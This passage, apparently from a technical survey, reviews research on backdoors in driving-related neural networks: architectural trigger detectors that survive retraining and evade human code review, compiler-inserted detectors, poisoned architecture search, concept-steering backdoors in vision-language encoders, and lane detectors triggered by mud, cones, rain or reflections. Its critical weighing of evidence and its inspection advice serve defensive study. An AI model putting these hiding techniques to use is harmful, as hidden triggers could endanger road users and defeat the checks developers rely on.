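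The calculation ignores how the pixels are arranged, so a sharp edge with six white and three black pixels would score 6/9 × 3/9, or about 0.22, almost as much as the checkerboard. The real detector responds strongly only when nearly pure black and nearly pure white appear within a span of three pixels. This seldom happens in a photograph, but a crisp black numeral on a white road sign might come close.

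To see why retraining leaves the backdoor in place, let h(x) be the features of image x, c the last layers and A the detector. The original network computes c(h(x)), and the altered one computes c(h(x) + A(x)). Training adjusts the weights in h and c, but A has no trainable weights. On clean images A(x) is close to zero, so the two networks give nearly the same answers and training has almost no error to correct. When the trigger appears, A(x) is so large that the features have little effect on the output.

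This protection fails if the detector often fires on clean images. The false detections then cause errors during training, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that in some designs the learned layers came to cancel out the detector.

### Results after fine-tuning and retraining

The researchers first tested networks exactly as an attacker would deliver them, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They compared the architectural backdoor with BadNets and with a "handcrafted" attack, in which the attacker edits the weights of a finished network directly. Accuracy in per cent:

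| Attack | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 77.8 |
| BadNets | 81.2 | 10.1 |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0 | 19.6 |
| Architectural | 80.2 | 10.0 |

Guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. These results are best cases for the attacker, because the researchers trained 50 networks per attack and picked the most successful. The architectural backdoor had no real advantage over BadNets until somebody else trained the network further.

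Bober-Irizar and colleagues used road signs for that test. The attacker publishes a classifier for German signs, and a user fine-tunes it on a smaller set of 3,158 images of Belgian signs in ten matching classes. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the Belgian data and the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, but the architectural backdoor remained.

In the hardest test, the user discarded all the attacker's weights and trained from scratch on photographs of 12 celebrities. This removed the two weight-based backdoors, but not the architectural one. When the checkerboard was present, accuracy still fell to about an eighth of its usual level, no better than guessing. One retrained network identified every face with a checkerboard as Will Smith.

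The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith as the output class in advance. This design disrupts the features without steering them towards a particular class, so the output class depends on the victim's training. During fine-tuning on the Belgian signs, it sometimes changed from one stage to the next. An attacker using this design could make a car's classifier misread a stop sign, but could not choose "speed limit" as the result.

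The tests also placed the checkerboard digitally, always at 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom left corner. A printed checkerboard would grow in the image as a car approached. From far away its squares would blur into grey, and from close up each square would fill many pixels, so black and white would mix only along the edges. The experiments did not measure how often the detector would fire at distances in between.

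### Twelve designs for any trigger

In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), Langford, Shumailov and colleagues set out to design an architectural backdoor that could detect any pattern and let the attacker choose the wrong answer. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

Their detectors consist of logic gates, which turn ones and zeros into other ones and zeros by a fixed rule. Ordinary network operations can imitate these gates without any learned weights, and enough gates together can check for any combination of pixel values. Banning suspicious combinations of operations would not stop this, because the researchers found 1,067 exact ways to build one common type of gate with only four operations.

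One of their constructions is even harder to train away than the checkerboard detector. Let f(x) be the network's output and d(x) a detector that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The altered network outputs f(x) · (1 − d(x)), so when the trigger is present it outputs zero for every class, whatever its weights. Even training on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger would not repair it, because the zeroed output passes no correction back to the weights.

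Langford and colleagues sort architectural backdoors by three properties:

- The detector either uses only operations on the input or compares the input with constants stored in the network.
- Its signal either travels on a separate path, passes through the network's normal layers, or alternates between the two.
- The backdoor either produces an output of the attacker's choice or merely makes the network fail.

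Two detectors, three paths and two goals give twelve types of backdoor. The researchers built all twelve and trained them on CIFAR-10, and each had an attack success rate of 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. When they trained a clean and a backdoored network from the same random starting point, the weights were identical to the last bit, so examining the weights could not have told the two networks apart.

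The designs left other traces. Eleven of the twelve made the network between 3.5% and 8% slower, and the twelfth took over a hundred times as long. Ten needed only 6 to 22 extra lines of code in a minimal version. A developer who had timed a trusted copy of the same network on the same hardware might notice a 5% slowdown, but without that comparison the slowdown would look like an ordinary difference between implementations.

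The perfect scores also depend on the detector receiving exactly the pixel values it was built to find, which it did because the researchers used a digital checkerboard throughout. They could disrupt the backdoors by adding one simple learned layer before the network and another after it. The first layer changed the pixel values entering the network. A camera also changes pixel values, through exposure, distance, blur and compression, so a strict detector would probably miss a printed trigger.

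An attacker could make the detector more tolerant, but it might then react to clean images. When Langford and colleagues put imprecise detectors into a finished network with 92.96% accuracy, most caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but one reduced it to 90.76%. They did not test the detectors' tolerance with a real camera, which would matter most for a vehicle.

### What human reviewers noticed

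Anyone can read the extra code, so Langford and colleagues tested whether readers would spot it. They recruited 11 people from one university computer science department, including five undergraduates and five doctoral candidates. The participants first picked the network design they preferred from each pair, without any warning about backdoors. When one design in a pair had a backdoor, they picked it about a third of the time. They explained their choices mainly by simplicity, coding style and familiarity.

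The researchers then told the participants about architectural backdoors and gave them two minutes per network to look for suspicious parts. The participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 cases (37%), according to the individual entries in the results, although the printed total is 10. They also suspected something in 10 of the 25 times they viewed a clean network. They had low confidence in half of their correct identifications.

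Detection rates differed greatly between designs. Two of the six backdoored networks account for 8 of the 11 finds. Participants found the backdoors in the other four only 3 times in 19. One of those four used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like an ordinary "x", and the code editor highlighted these letters with a warning.

Langford and colleagues call their study anecdotal because it was so small. Two minutes is also far less time than a security reviewer would spend on code for a car. The study shows that a quick look is not enough, but not how often a specialist with a day and the right tools would fail. The researchers also tried two chatbots in January 2024. Google's Bard found about half of the six backdoors and GPT-3.5 found almost none, but both are far weaker than current coding models.

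*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), overstates this evidence by describing the participants as professional reviewers. It also reports that a backdoor by Langford and colleagues kept a 96.2% success rate after retraining on ImageNet, but the 2024 text of their paper does not include that result. The figure is unreliable unless it can be found in the original work.

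### Where an inspector can look

An architectural backdoor has to use a signal whose meaning the attacker can predict without knowing the weights. Langford and colleagues point out that a typical network has few such signals: the raw image, the final output, and features from any pretrained layers that the user keeps frozen. An inspector can trace where each of these goes and check that no fixed operations come before the learned layers. Freezing a shared backbone to save training time therefore adds another place to inspect.

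Diagrams of the network help only if they are complete. One common drawing tool shows only the components with learned weights, so it omits most architectural backdoors. Even a full diagram can mislead, because part of YOLOv5, a widely used and benign object detector, looks much like a backdoor.

A network may also contain a backdoor even when its source code is clean. Before a network runs on a chip, a compiler or export tool translates it into a graph of basic operations. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, an attack in which a tampered compiler inserts the trigger detector during this translation. Reading the source code would not reveal the detector, and retraining would not help because the same compiler would insert it again. The survey recommends comparing the exported graph with a trusted description of the intended design. This works well for added branches but less well when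 the hidden logic is spread across many normal layers, and it requires the developer to have kept a trusted description.

Childress and colleagues group the other methods into searches for a trigger, analyses of which parts of the input most affect the network's output, and formal proofs. The proofs determine whether any image very close to a given one would activate a hidden branch. They require a great deal of computation for large networks, and they would miss a trigger that changes the image by more than the permitted distance, as a sticker on a sign may well do.

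Childress and colleagues also describe a backdoor that moves information between users. A server often processes several people's requests together in a batch, and each answer should depend only on that person's input. Küchler and colleagues built architectures that break this separation, so that one user's trigger can overwrite another user's result, reveal it or shift it slightly. Similar leaks can happen by accident. In one case, 269 published models leaked information within a batch because they misused an operation that converts numbers to a more compact format.

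A car that runs its own networks doesn't batch its images with other users' images, but it may process images from several of its cameras together. In principle, a trigger in front of one camera could then change the network's output for another. This is an inference from the mechanism, not an experimental finding. An inspector can easily test for accidental leaks by running an image alone and then alongside different images, which should give the same result. A backdoor that activates only on a trigger would still pass this test, so the inspector would also need to check the network's computational graph for operations that combine different images.

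### Architecture search as a target

Developers increasingly use an algorithm to design the network, which raises the question of whether an attacker could make it build in a backdoor. DARTS, one such search method, places all the candidate operations in one supernet, which mixes their outputs. Each operation o has a score α_o, and its share in the mixture is exp(α_o) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the candidates' scores. Training adjusts the scores along with the weights. DARTS then keeps the operations with the highest scores and trains the resulting network from scratch.

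Bober-Irizar and colleagues changed the objective of this search to favour designs that did worse with the trigger than without it. On images of handwritten digits, the search produced designs with the intended effect, but the effect was too small to change many predictions and disappeared within a few passes of fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that DARTS had too few kinds of connection to choose from. If so, a search with more kinds might succeed.

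According to Childress and colleagues, a method called EVAS did succeed, by rewarding the search when it finds designs with a dormant shortcut that a trigger activates. They say the weakness survives training on clean data because ordinary training soon finds suitable weights for the shortcut again. Both attacks assume the attacker can rewrite the search objective, which requires access to the developer's code.

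Changing only the data is much harder. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, altered up to 10% of the CIFAR-10 images that DARTS used for its search. They wanted it to find a poor design and did not try to plant a trigger. To isolate the effect on the design, they trained every resulting network on clean data. Accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Change to the search data | 1% altered | 5% altered | 10% altered |
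|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, barely visible changes | 97.07 | 97.07 | 97.18 |
| Random noise | 97.15 | 97.19 | 97.06 |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05 | 96.20 | 96.37 |

DARTS reached 97.20% without any attack, and designs picked at random from the same options reached 96.88%. The optimised changes therefore had no more effect than noise, even though the attacker knew the search method in detail. Coalson and colleagues suggest that the clean images, which outnumber the altered ones, keep steering the search back to useful operations.

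When 5% or more of the labels were wrong, the search did worse than random choice. But the loss was only about one percentage point, and results varied by nearly half a point between runs. Poor labels could therefore waste a developer's computing budget without making the network dangerous. The experiment had no trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors. If an attacker cannot easily use data to make the search choose bad operations, making it assemble a working trigger detector should be harder still.

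### Encoders and backbones that serve several tasks

Developers can build several applications on one downloaded encoder, which turns images or text into features much as a shared backbone does. In *BadNets*, a backdoor in such inherited layers became much weaker after the user retrained the rest of the network on Swedish signs. An architectural backdoor in the encoder does not depend on the weights to survive retraining, as the test on Belgian signs showed for a single task.

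Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the idea to several tasks. They worked with vision-language models, which process images and text together. Their backdoor adds a fixed set of numbers s to the features φ(x) at one layer:

φ̃(x) = φ(x) + s · T(x)

T(x) is 1 if the trigger is in the input and 0 otherwise, so the model behaves exactly as before on clean inputs. The attacker calculates s beforehand as the average difference between the model's features for inputs with and without a chosen concept, such as violence or a brand name. Adding s shifts the model towards that concept. Briglia and colleagues used this to affect answers to questions about images, image generation, search results and classification, without altering any training data.

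How much the backdoor harms a task depends on how the task's head uses the shared features. If the backdoor shifts the features by s and a head multiplies them by a matrix W, the head's output changes by W·s. This change may be large for some heads, but it is zero for a head that doesn't use the direction of s. A backdoor built to disrupt sign recognition could therefore leave lane detection on the same backbone unaffected, and a developer who tested only lane detection would miss it.

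The experiments of Briglia and colleagues did not involve driving. Their trigger is text, so a roadside object could not set it off. In a car, the trigger would have to arrive through something like a spoken request or a written navigation instruction. Retraining from scratch would probably disable the backdoor. The code that adds s would remain, but the new weights would represent concepts differently, so the old s would no longer point towards the attacker's concept. A more realistic victim is a developer who keeps the pretrained weights, as most users of these models do.

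### Early exits and a slowdown triggered by rain

Attackers can also target networks with early exits, which save time and energy by stopping once their confidence in a prediction about an image is high enough. A trigger can keep these networks from stopping early. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), describes several such attacks.

In one of them, EfficFrog, the attacker trains the early exits to give every class about the same probability when the trigger is present. The early exits are then too uncertain to give an answer, so the image travels through all the layers to the final exit. The attacker leaves that exit out of this training, so the answer can still be correct but arrives late. A test that measures only accuracy would miss the backdoor. The attack requires control of only part of the training, and it was tested on CIFAR-10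 and ImageNet.

A 2024 paper in *IEEE Access* by Huang and colleagues, included in the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, is more closely related to driving. Huang and colleagues attacked early-exit networks using either a patch or simulated rain as the trigger, and one of their three image collections was the German traffic signs. They assume the attacker controls the whole training process. Rain alone can trigger their backdoor, unlike the storm in the VillainNet scenario.

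Rain also helps hide this backdoor. Rainy images are harder to classify, so even an early-exit network without the backdoor would use more layers on them, and engineers might accept the delay as normal. To find the backdoor, they would need to run the suspect network and a clean one on the same rainy images and compare how many layers each uses, since the two may not differ in accuracy.

At worst, the attack makes the network run every layer once. If the car's engineers always left time for that in the schedule, the backdoor wastes energy but doesn't delay decisions. If they planned around the average time, a late result could matter, because a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres in an extra 50 milliseconds. Tests on single pictures of signs cannot show whether a real system would lose that much time.

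Other slowdown attacks work on driving data without a backdoor, so a slow detector is not proof that somebody tampered with its training. The survey lists Phantom Sponge, tested on road scenes, and SlowLiDAR, tested on laser scans from the KITTI driving collection. Both use altered inputs to flood an object detector with candidate objects that it must sort through. This extra work has no simple limit such as the number of layers, so planning for the worst case is harder.

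Some vision networks, known as mixtures of experts, use a small router to send each image to one of several specialised parts, or experts. A backdoor could in principle sit in one expert, or in the router, causing it to send triggered images to that expert. The early-exit results do not establish this, because those attacks only had to make a network less confident, while an attack on the router would have to make it choose a particular expert.

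### The hiding places compared

Of the constructions above, only the checkerboard backdoor and the slowdown by Huang and colleagues involved a driving-related task, which in both cases was classifying single pictures of traffic signs. In the table, "retraining" means training all weights from scratch on clean data unless the entry mentions fine-tuning.

| Hiding place | What the attacker must control | Does retraining remove it? | What inspection could reveal |
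|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights of a shared backbone | Training data or the published weights | Yes; partial retraining may only weaken it | Lower accuracy on some classes than an honest copy |
| One subnetwork of a supernet | Training of the whole supernet | Yes; the effect of fine-tuning is unknown | A high attack success rate, if the tester tries the right subnetwork and trigger |
| Fixed operations in the network's code | The file that defines the architecture | No | A path from the raw image around the learned layers; slightly longer running time |
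| Fixed shift in a shared encoder | The encoder's code and one stored set of numbers | Probably disarms it, though the code remains | A condition that depends on particular input text |
| Compiler or export tool | The software that translates the finished network | No, if the same tool translates it again | Operations in the exported graph that are absent from the intended design |
| Automated architecture search | The search objective; altered data alone had little effect | Disputed: one weak backdoor faded in fine-tuning, while EVAS reportedly survives clean training | Changes to the search code; unexplained shortcuts in the design |
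| Early exits | Part or all of the training | Yes, if the training code is clean | More layers used than in an honest network on the same images |

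## Rain, light and lens dirt: experiments on recorded driving data

Researchers have also attacked networks that process whole street scenes recorded from a moving car. In most of these experiments, weather is a disturbance in which the trigger must still work, not the trigger itself. At least one account of an early rain experiment has mistaken the rain for the trigger.

### The rain experiment of 2019

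In *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that removes raindrops from camera images. A developer can run such a network before the object detectors so that they receive a dry-looking picture. The network learns from pairs of images showing the same scene with and without drops. The researchers pasted a red traffic light into the wet image of a pair and a green one at the same spot in the dry image, so the network learned to turn the red light green as it removed the drops. They altered 6.25% of the pairs and pasted five lights into each. They used the same method to make the network turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign.

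In the original paper, which also circulates under the title *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, the red-to-green swap has no trigger, so a tester who showed the network a few red lights could have caught it. A separate version is triggered by a cartoon pattern that must appear together with the traffic light. In training, half of the pasted lights had the pattern and turned green, and the other half stayed red. A later survey, *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022), describes the attack as a "natural trigger" that works in special weather such as a rainy day, but the original paper does not support that description.

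Rain would matter if a car switched the cleaning network on only when its lens was wet, because the weather would then determine which network runs, as in the storm scenario for supernets. Ding and colleagues do not describe such a switch, and they do not report results separately for wet and dry images.

The paper gives no attack success rate either. It uses SSIM, a score for how alike two images are, to compare the network's output with the attacker's intended picture. The recoloured light was about 2.9 times as similar to the intended green light as the original red one had been, and about 2.6 times with the cartoon trigger. For the speed-limit sign the ratio was only 1.1, partly because 30 and 80 signs already look much alike. SSIM for ordinary cleaning fell by at most 0.35%. These figures show that the network repainted the lights, but they don't measure how often a downstream detector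 would have read them as green.

### Shapeless mud on the road

Lane detection offers better evidence because several groups have attacked it and measured the results under different weather or light. A lane detector outputs a series of points along each lane line, which the car can use to steer. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor called BadLANE that shifts all these points sideways when mud appears in the image. They tested it on TuSimple, which has 3,626 motorway images for training and 2,782 for testing.

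The trigger is 900 brown pixels scattered over a small square, or about 0.1% of the image. Its position and shape change from one poisoned image to the next, so the network can rely only on the colour and the approximate number of pixels. This helps an attacker because a patch of mud doesn't need a particular shape to work as a trigger, whereas a fixed sticker looks different from every angle.

Weather also changes colours. To handle this, the researchers used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it adapts quickly to new ones. Each task pairs a clean road image with the same image containing mud under simulated conditions such as sunlight, shadow or rain. A second network, the generator, learns to produce a pattern that affects the lane detector's internal features the same way the mud does in those conditions. After many tasks, its patterns combine information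 from several conditions. Most of the poisoned images contain these patterns, and a smaller number contain mud in simulated weather.

With 10% of the training images poisoned, Zhang and colleagues compared the mud with three older triggers. These are the success rates for a 60-pixel shift on LaneATT, one of four lane detectors they attacked, in per cent:

| Trigger | Unchanged scene | Sunlight | Shadow | Rain | Snow |
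|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 93.9 | 76.8 | 52.3 | 81.5 | 71.4 |
| Blended image | 93.3 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 78.7 | 66.1 |
| Traffic cones | 94.2 | 51.4 | 52.4 | 78.6 | 60.3 |
| Mud (BadLANE) | 94.4 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 92.4 |

On the other three detectors, the mud scored between 85.0% and 96.4% in the same four conditions. Clean accuracy fell from 95.8% to 95.0% on LaneATT, and by at most 2.1 points on any detector. Without meta-learning, the average score across the four conditions was 5 to 10 points lower, so most of the effect came from the mud itself.

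"Success rate" here means the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them, not the share of images on which the attack works. Even failed attacks seem to score well above zero. On one detector, PolyLaneNet, the white square scored between 52.6% and 52.9% in every condition, including the unchanged scene. Such constant scores suggest that the network ignored the square and that a failed attack scores about 53%. Perhaps the scoring also counts rows of the image where neither the label nor the prediction has a lane. If so, the cones in sunlight failed completely, even though their 51.4% score seems to suggest that they worked half the time.

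The results are easier to interpret for a different goal, making all the lanes disappear. The mud averaged between 91.4% and 96.9% across the four detectors, while the blended image scored only 5.3% on PolyLaneNet. A third goal, straightening curved lanes, is a poor test of any trigger. Every trigger scored between 86% and 95%, probably because most motorway lanes are nearly straight and the correct answer already counts as a success.

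Poisoning fewer images also worked, though less well. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 36 images, the shift attack scored 74.1% on LaneATT, roughly halfway between the apparent floor and full success.

### A small robot with a dirty lens

Zhang and colleagues also put the backdoored LaneATT detector on a JetBot, a small wheeled robot, and let it drive along a straight indoor track at 1 km/h. They laid A4-sized stickers of mud on the track or dirtied up to 10% of the lens. An attack counted as a success if the robot left its lane. They made 20 runs for each combination, 180 in all. The share of runs in which the robot left its lane, in per cent:

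| Camera and light | Clean track and lens | Mud sticker | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, ordinary indoor light | 5 | 95 | 85 |
| Tilted 30° down, ordinary indoor light | 5 | 90 | 85 |
| Level, ten times brighter | 10 | 90 | 75 |

This experiment goes further than a test on recorded images, because a wrongly detected lane moved a real machine. The dirty lens is particularly relevant to cars, which collect dirt without an attacker's help. But the published results do not include a control in which a detector trained without the backdoor drives with the same stickers and dirty lens. Dirt can confuse that kind of detector too, so the backdoor may not have caused all the departures.

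The samples are also small. A result of 15 departures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 51% and 91%. The robot's simple control program followed the detected lanes on a track without traffic or bends. Even the bright condition, about 1,000 lux, was far dimmer than direct sunlight. The track also had no rain, so the weather results come entirely from edited images.

### Natural-looking poison and recorded darkness

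Zhang and colleagues admit their generated patterns are fairly obvious, so a person checking the training images might notice them. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, addressed this weakness by using an image generator to add a small patch of mud or a traffic cone to the road, at the spot where changes to the image would most affect the lane detector's error. Both groups assume the attacker knows which type of detector the victim will train.

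Liao and colleagues used TuSimple and CULane, a larger collection dominated by city driving, again with a 10% poisoning rate. On CULane, clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.2% for LaneATT and from 85.5% to 82.4% for ADNet, the detector that lost the most. The next table gives the success rate of the mud trigger for a 60-pixel shift, in per cent:

| Detector | Normal light | Shadow | Glare | Night |
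|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 74.5 | 72.1 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| ADNet | 69.5 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 62.2 |
| SCNN | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 62.5 |
| RESA | 77.1 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 72.3 |

CULane includes drives at night and in glare, so this test used real lighting with artificial mud. Darkness reduced the success rate by 5 to 7 points on every detector, while shadow and glare made little difference. With the painted cones, the success rate fell by only 2 to 4 points at night, probably because the cones stand out better in the dark.

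These scores are lower than BadLANE's, but a failed attack also scores lower on CULane. When Liao and colleagues shrank the mud patch from 40 × 40 to 10 × 10 pixels, the score on LaneATT fell to 32.2%. A failed attack therefore cannot score much higher than that, so a score of 70% reflects a substantial effect.

The researchers also photographed real cones on four closed roads by day and night. The backdoored LaneATT detector had a success rate of 57% on 100 of these photographs. When the researchers used software to alter the photographs, the rate fell to 45% with added rain, 48% with blur and 49% with objects blocking the view. Rain therefore removed about a fifth of the success rate, though the researchers call the drops slight. As in the robot test, the published results do not include a detector without the backdoor run on the same photographs.

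Retraining on clean images weakened both lane backdoors without removing them. After 50 passes through the clean data, the success rate fell by 7.4 points for BadLANE and by 10.5 points for Liao and colleagues' attack. Fine-tuning a downloaded lane detector on clean images may therefore not make it safe.

### Reflections that make a model talk too long

Light can also be the trigger itself. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used faint reflections, like those on a car's windscreen, to attack two vision-language models that answer questions about driving scenes. They took images and questions from a collection called DriveLM and blended a faint bicycle, car, bird or other object into the front camera's view in 10% of the training images. They also put a long, irrelevant text before the correct answer, either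 a funny story or a false notice that the model needed an update. The backdoor is meant to delay the answer without changing it.

In this study, the success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produced the irrelevant text. It ranged from 0% to 45.8% for Qwen2-VL, the smaller model, and from 13.4% to 42.9% for LLaMA-Adapter, the larger one. The rate varied widely with the reflected object and the text. For a reflected bicycle with the false update notice, the results table lists 38.5% for Qwen2-VL and 42.9% for LLaMA-Adapter, but the body of the paper swaps the two figures.

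Poisoning more images made the attack on LLaMA-Adapter much stronger. With a bicycle reflection, the success rate rose from 2.9% when 5% of the images were poisoned to 70.9% at 20%. The table lists identical results for both texts at poisoning rates of 5%, 15% and 20%, but not at 10%. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match so closely, so these entries need checking against the original data.

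The evidence for a dangerous delay is weak. In the example that Liu and colleagues highlight, the average answer grew 29%, from 176.7 to 228.8 words. They measured length rather than time, and a longer answer delays braking only if the car waits for the whole answer. A model that needs 177 words on a clean image would already be too slow to decide when to brake. The tables also don't include a model trained without poisoned data, so they don't show how much the poisoning reduced accuracy on clean images.

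All the reflections were digital overlays, whereas a reflection on a real windscreen moves with the car and changes with the angle of the sun. Reflections of objects absent from the training data also triggered the backdoor, especially when the objects were similar to the original, such as a motorbike in place of a bicycle. If real reflections had the same effect, ordinary traffic could trigger the backdoor by accident.

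### New triggers in 2026

Few backdoor studies use weather itself as the trigger. Huang and colleagues do so in their rain attack on early-exit networks. In *WBA*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) present what they call a weather backdoor attack on semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as road, car or pedestrian.

Attackers more often want a trigger that works in any weather. *BadDreamer* (2026) targets video world models, networks that predict how a driving scene will continue. Its trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow jacket. The poisoned clips show the rider in sunny, overcast, rainy and night scenes, with shadows and brightness adjusted to match, so the network learns to recognise the rider rather than one kind of light. BadLANE's generated mud patterns serve the same purpose.

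### A common trigger is easier to find

An attacker who uses rain as the trigger doesn't need anyone at the roadside, but rain also appears in ordinary testing. Suppose a network is normally 96% accurate, 5% of the test images show rain, and the backdoor makes all of those fail. Overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 96%, or about 91%. A tester might blame the five-point drop on a difficult test set. Splitting the results by weather would show that the extra failures occur in rain, because accuracy would be 96% on dry images and zero on rainy ones.

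More generally, the measured accuracy is about a(1 − qs), where a is the normal accuracy, q is the share of test images that show the condition, and s is the attack success rate. The attacker can hide the backdoor by reducing q or s, but either change makes the attack less useful.

Reducing s makes the backdoor fail more often. If it worked on only one in ten rainy images, accuracy in the rain would be about 86% and overall accuracy would be 95.5%. As with the early-exit attack, even results split by weather might then look normal unless the tester had a network without the backdoor for comparison.

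An attacker can reduce q by choosing a rarer condition. A condition present in one of every thousand images would appear about three times in a test set the size of TuSimple's, and those three failures would lower the average by only 0.1 points. Someone would have to examine individual errors to find the pattern. But a car driven for an hour a day would meet the same condition for less than four seconds a day on average, and the attacker could not choose when.

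An attacker can avoid much of this risk by combining two conditions. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), one attack on segmentation activates only when the trigger is on a particular kind of object, such as the back of a red car. An attacker could similarly require both rain and a sticker. A test in the rain without the sticker would show nothing unusual, but somebody would have to place the sticker and wait for rain. *FIGhost* (2025) instead uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, which lets the attacker control when the attack happens. Using ink loses the main advantage of weather, which is that nobody has to touch anything near the road.

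BadLANE falls between these extremes. Ten mud patterns absent from the training data also trigger its backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues consider a strength. BadLANE's high clean accuracy suggests that ordinary brown objects beside a motorway rarely trigger it. On muddy rural roads, though, the backdoor might activate so often that drivers would complain and engineers would investigate.

Any of these tests can fail if the attacker has altered the test data. Developers often set aside part of one collection for testing. If someone poisoned the whole collection before the split, the test labels would mark the attacker's answer as correct, and a network with a rain backdoor would appear to perform perfectly in the rain. A test split by weather therefore needs images from an independent source, with labels that the supplier of the training data could not change.

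### What software rain leaves out

Most of the rain in these experiments was simulated in software. This lets a researcher run the same image with and without rain and attribute any change in the output to the rain, which isn't possible with two recorded drives because they never differ in weather alone. The researcher can also increase the rain gradually and see when a trigger stops working.

Simulations of rain can differ greatly. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) simulated fog by setting 5% of the lidar readings to zero, and rain by lowering the friction between tyres and road from 0.9 to 0.5. The backdoor still worked in both conditions, but neither change affects how a trigger looks to a camera.

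Even detailed simulated rain simplifies what a camera sees. Real drops on a lens bend and blur parts of the scene, wet asphalt reflects headlights, and spray hides the lower half of the car ahead. The camera lengthens its exposure as the sky darkens. Rain also changes the trigger itself, since paper soaks up water and mud washes away. Streaks drawn over a finished photograph reproduce few of these effects.

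If the same program produces the rain for both training and testing, a high success rate may only show that the network has learned to recognise that program's streaks. BadLANE used simulated conditions both to train its generator and to test the attack. On LaneATT, rain lowered BadLANE's success rate by only 0.7 points, while the rain that Liao and colleagues added to photographs of real cones lowered their attack's success rate by 12 points on the same type of detector. The triggers and training data also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but it does make the smaller drop a poor guide to real rain.

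In a better experiment, researchers would photograph the same trigger from the same spots on dry and wet days, then run a clean detector and a backdoored one on all the pictures. If the clean detector also failed on the wet pictures, they could tell how many of the errors came from the rain and how many from the backdoor.

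## Cones, stickers and mounted objects: tests with real sensors

A more demanding test puts a real object in front of a real sensor, which researchers have done with cones, balloons, luggage and road signs. In most of these experiments, they planted the backdoor by using software to add the trigger to recorded images or laser scans. The physical test therefore measures whether a network trained on a simulated trigger also responds to the real object.

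### Two cones beside the lane

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses two traffic cones as the trigger, placed close together in the next lane, one upright and one on its side. Cones are common, but the researchers found no such pair in the driving datasets they checked, so the backdoor would rarely activate by accident.

The researchers planted the backdoor in two ways, both requiring access only to the training data. In the first, they drew the cones into 20 to 100 of TuSimple's training images and changed the labels so that the lane bent the wrong way.

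The second method uses image scaling to hide the error from reviewers. Developers usually shrink images before training, and some pixels affect the smaller image far more than others. An attacker can alter those pixels so that a picture of a right-hand bend becomes a picture of a left-hand bend with cones when the program shrinks it. The label still describes a right-hand bend, which is correct for the picture a reviewer sees but wrong for the one the network learns from. The attacker has to know the scaling method, but 20 of the 21 public lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common methods.

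They measured the angle between the true direction of the lane and the predicted one. If g points from the car to the true far end of the lane and t to the predicted far end, the angle is arccos(g · t / (|g| |t|)). The averages below, in degrees, come from sets of 50 recorded images with the cones added:

| Detector | Honest network | Wrong labels, 20 images | Wrong labels, 100 images | Scaling, left bend read as right | Scaling, right bend read as left |
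|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 26.8 | 34.9 |
| LaneATT | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 | 21.3 |

This test included clean networks as a control, which the BadLANE robot test lacked. The cones barely affected them, so the backdoor caused nearly all of the error. Twenty poisoned images, about 0.6% of the training set, were enough to plant it. The 25° error appears to be measured in the image, where perspective distorts directions, so it does not mean that a car would steer 25° off course.

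Han and colleagues also claim a success rate of about 96% in the paper's introduction, but in the appendix they call the measured rate "very low". They explain that the conventional measure counts every lane line in the picture, while their attack bends only those around the car's own lane. The angles are better evidence than either description.

For the physical tests, the researchers used a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. With the cones in place, the small vehicle's network misclassified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, and the vehicle turned left and hit the roadside trees. The crash shows that the network's mistake can pass through the driving software and steer a real vehicle. But the researchers do not report the number of runs, the speeds, the distances to the cones or the lighting, nor any run on the same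 route with a network without the backdoor, so the test does not establish how often the attack works.

### Luggage on the roof

Lidar measures shape, so a lidar trigger can be any object that reflects enough laser points. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022; not the BadLANE group) describes using an object on a car's roof to hide the whole car from a detector called PIXOR.

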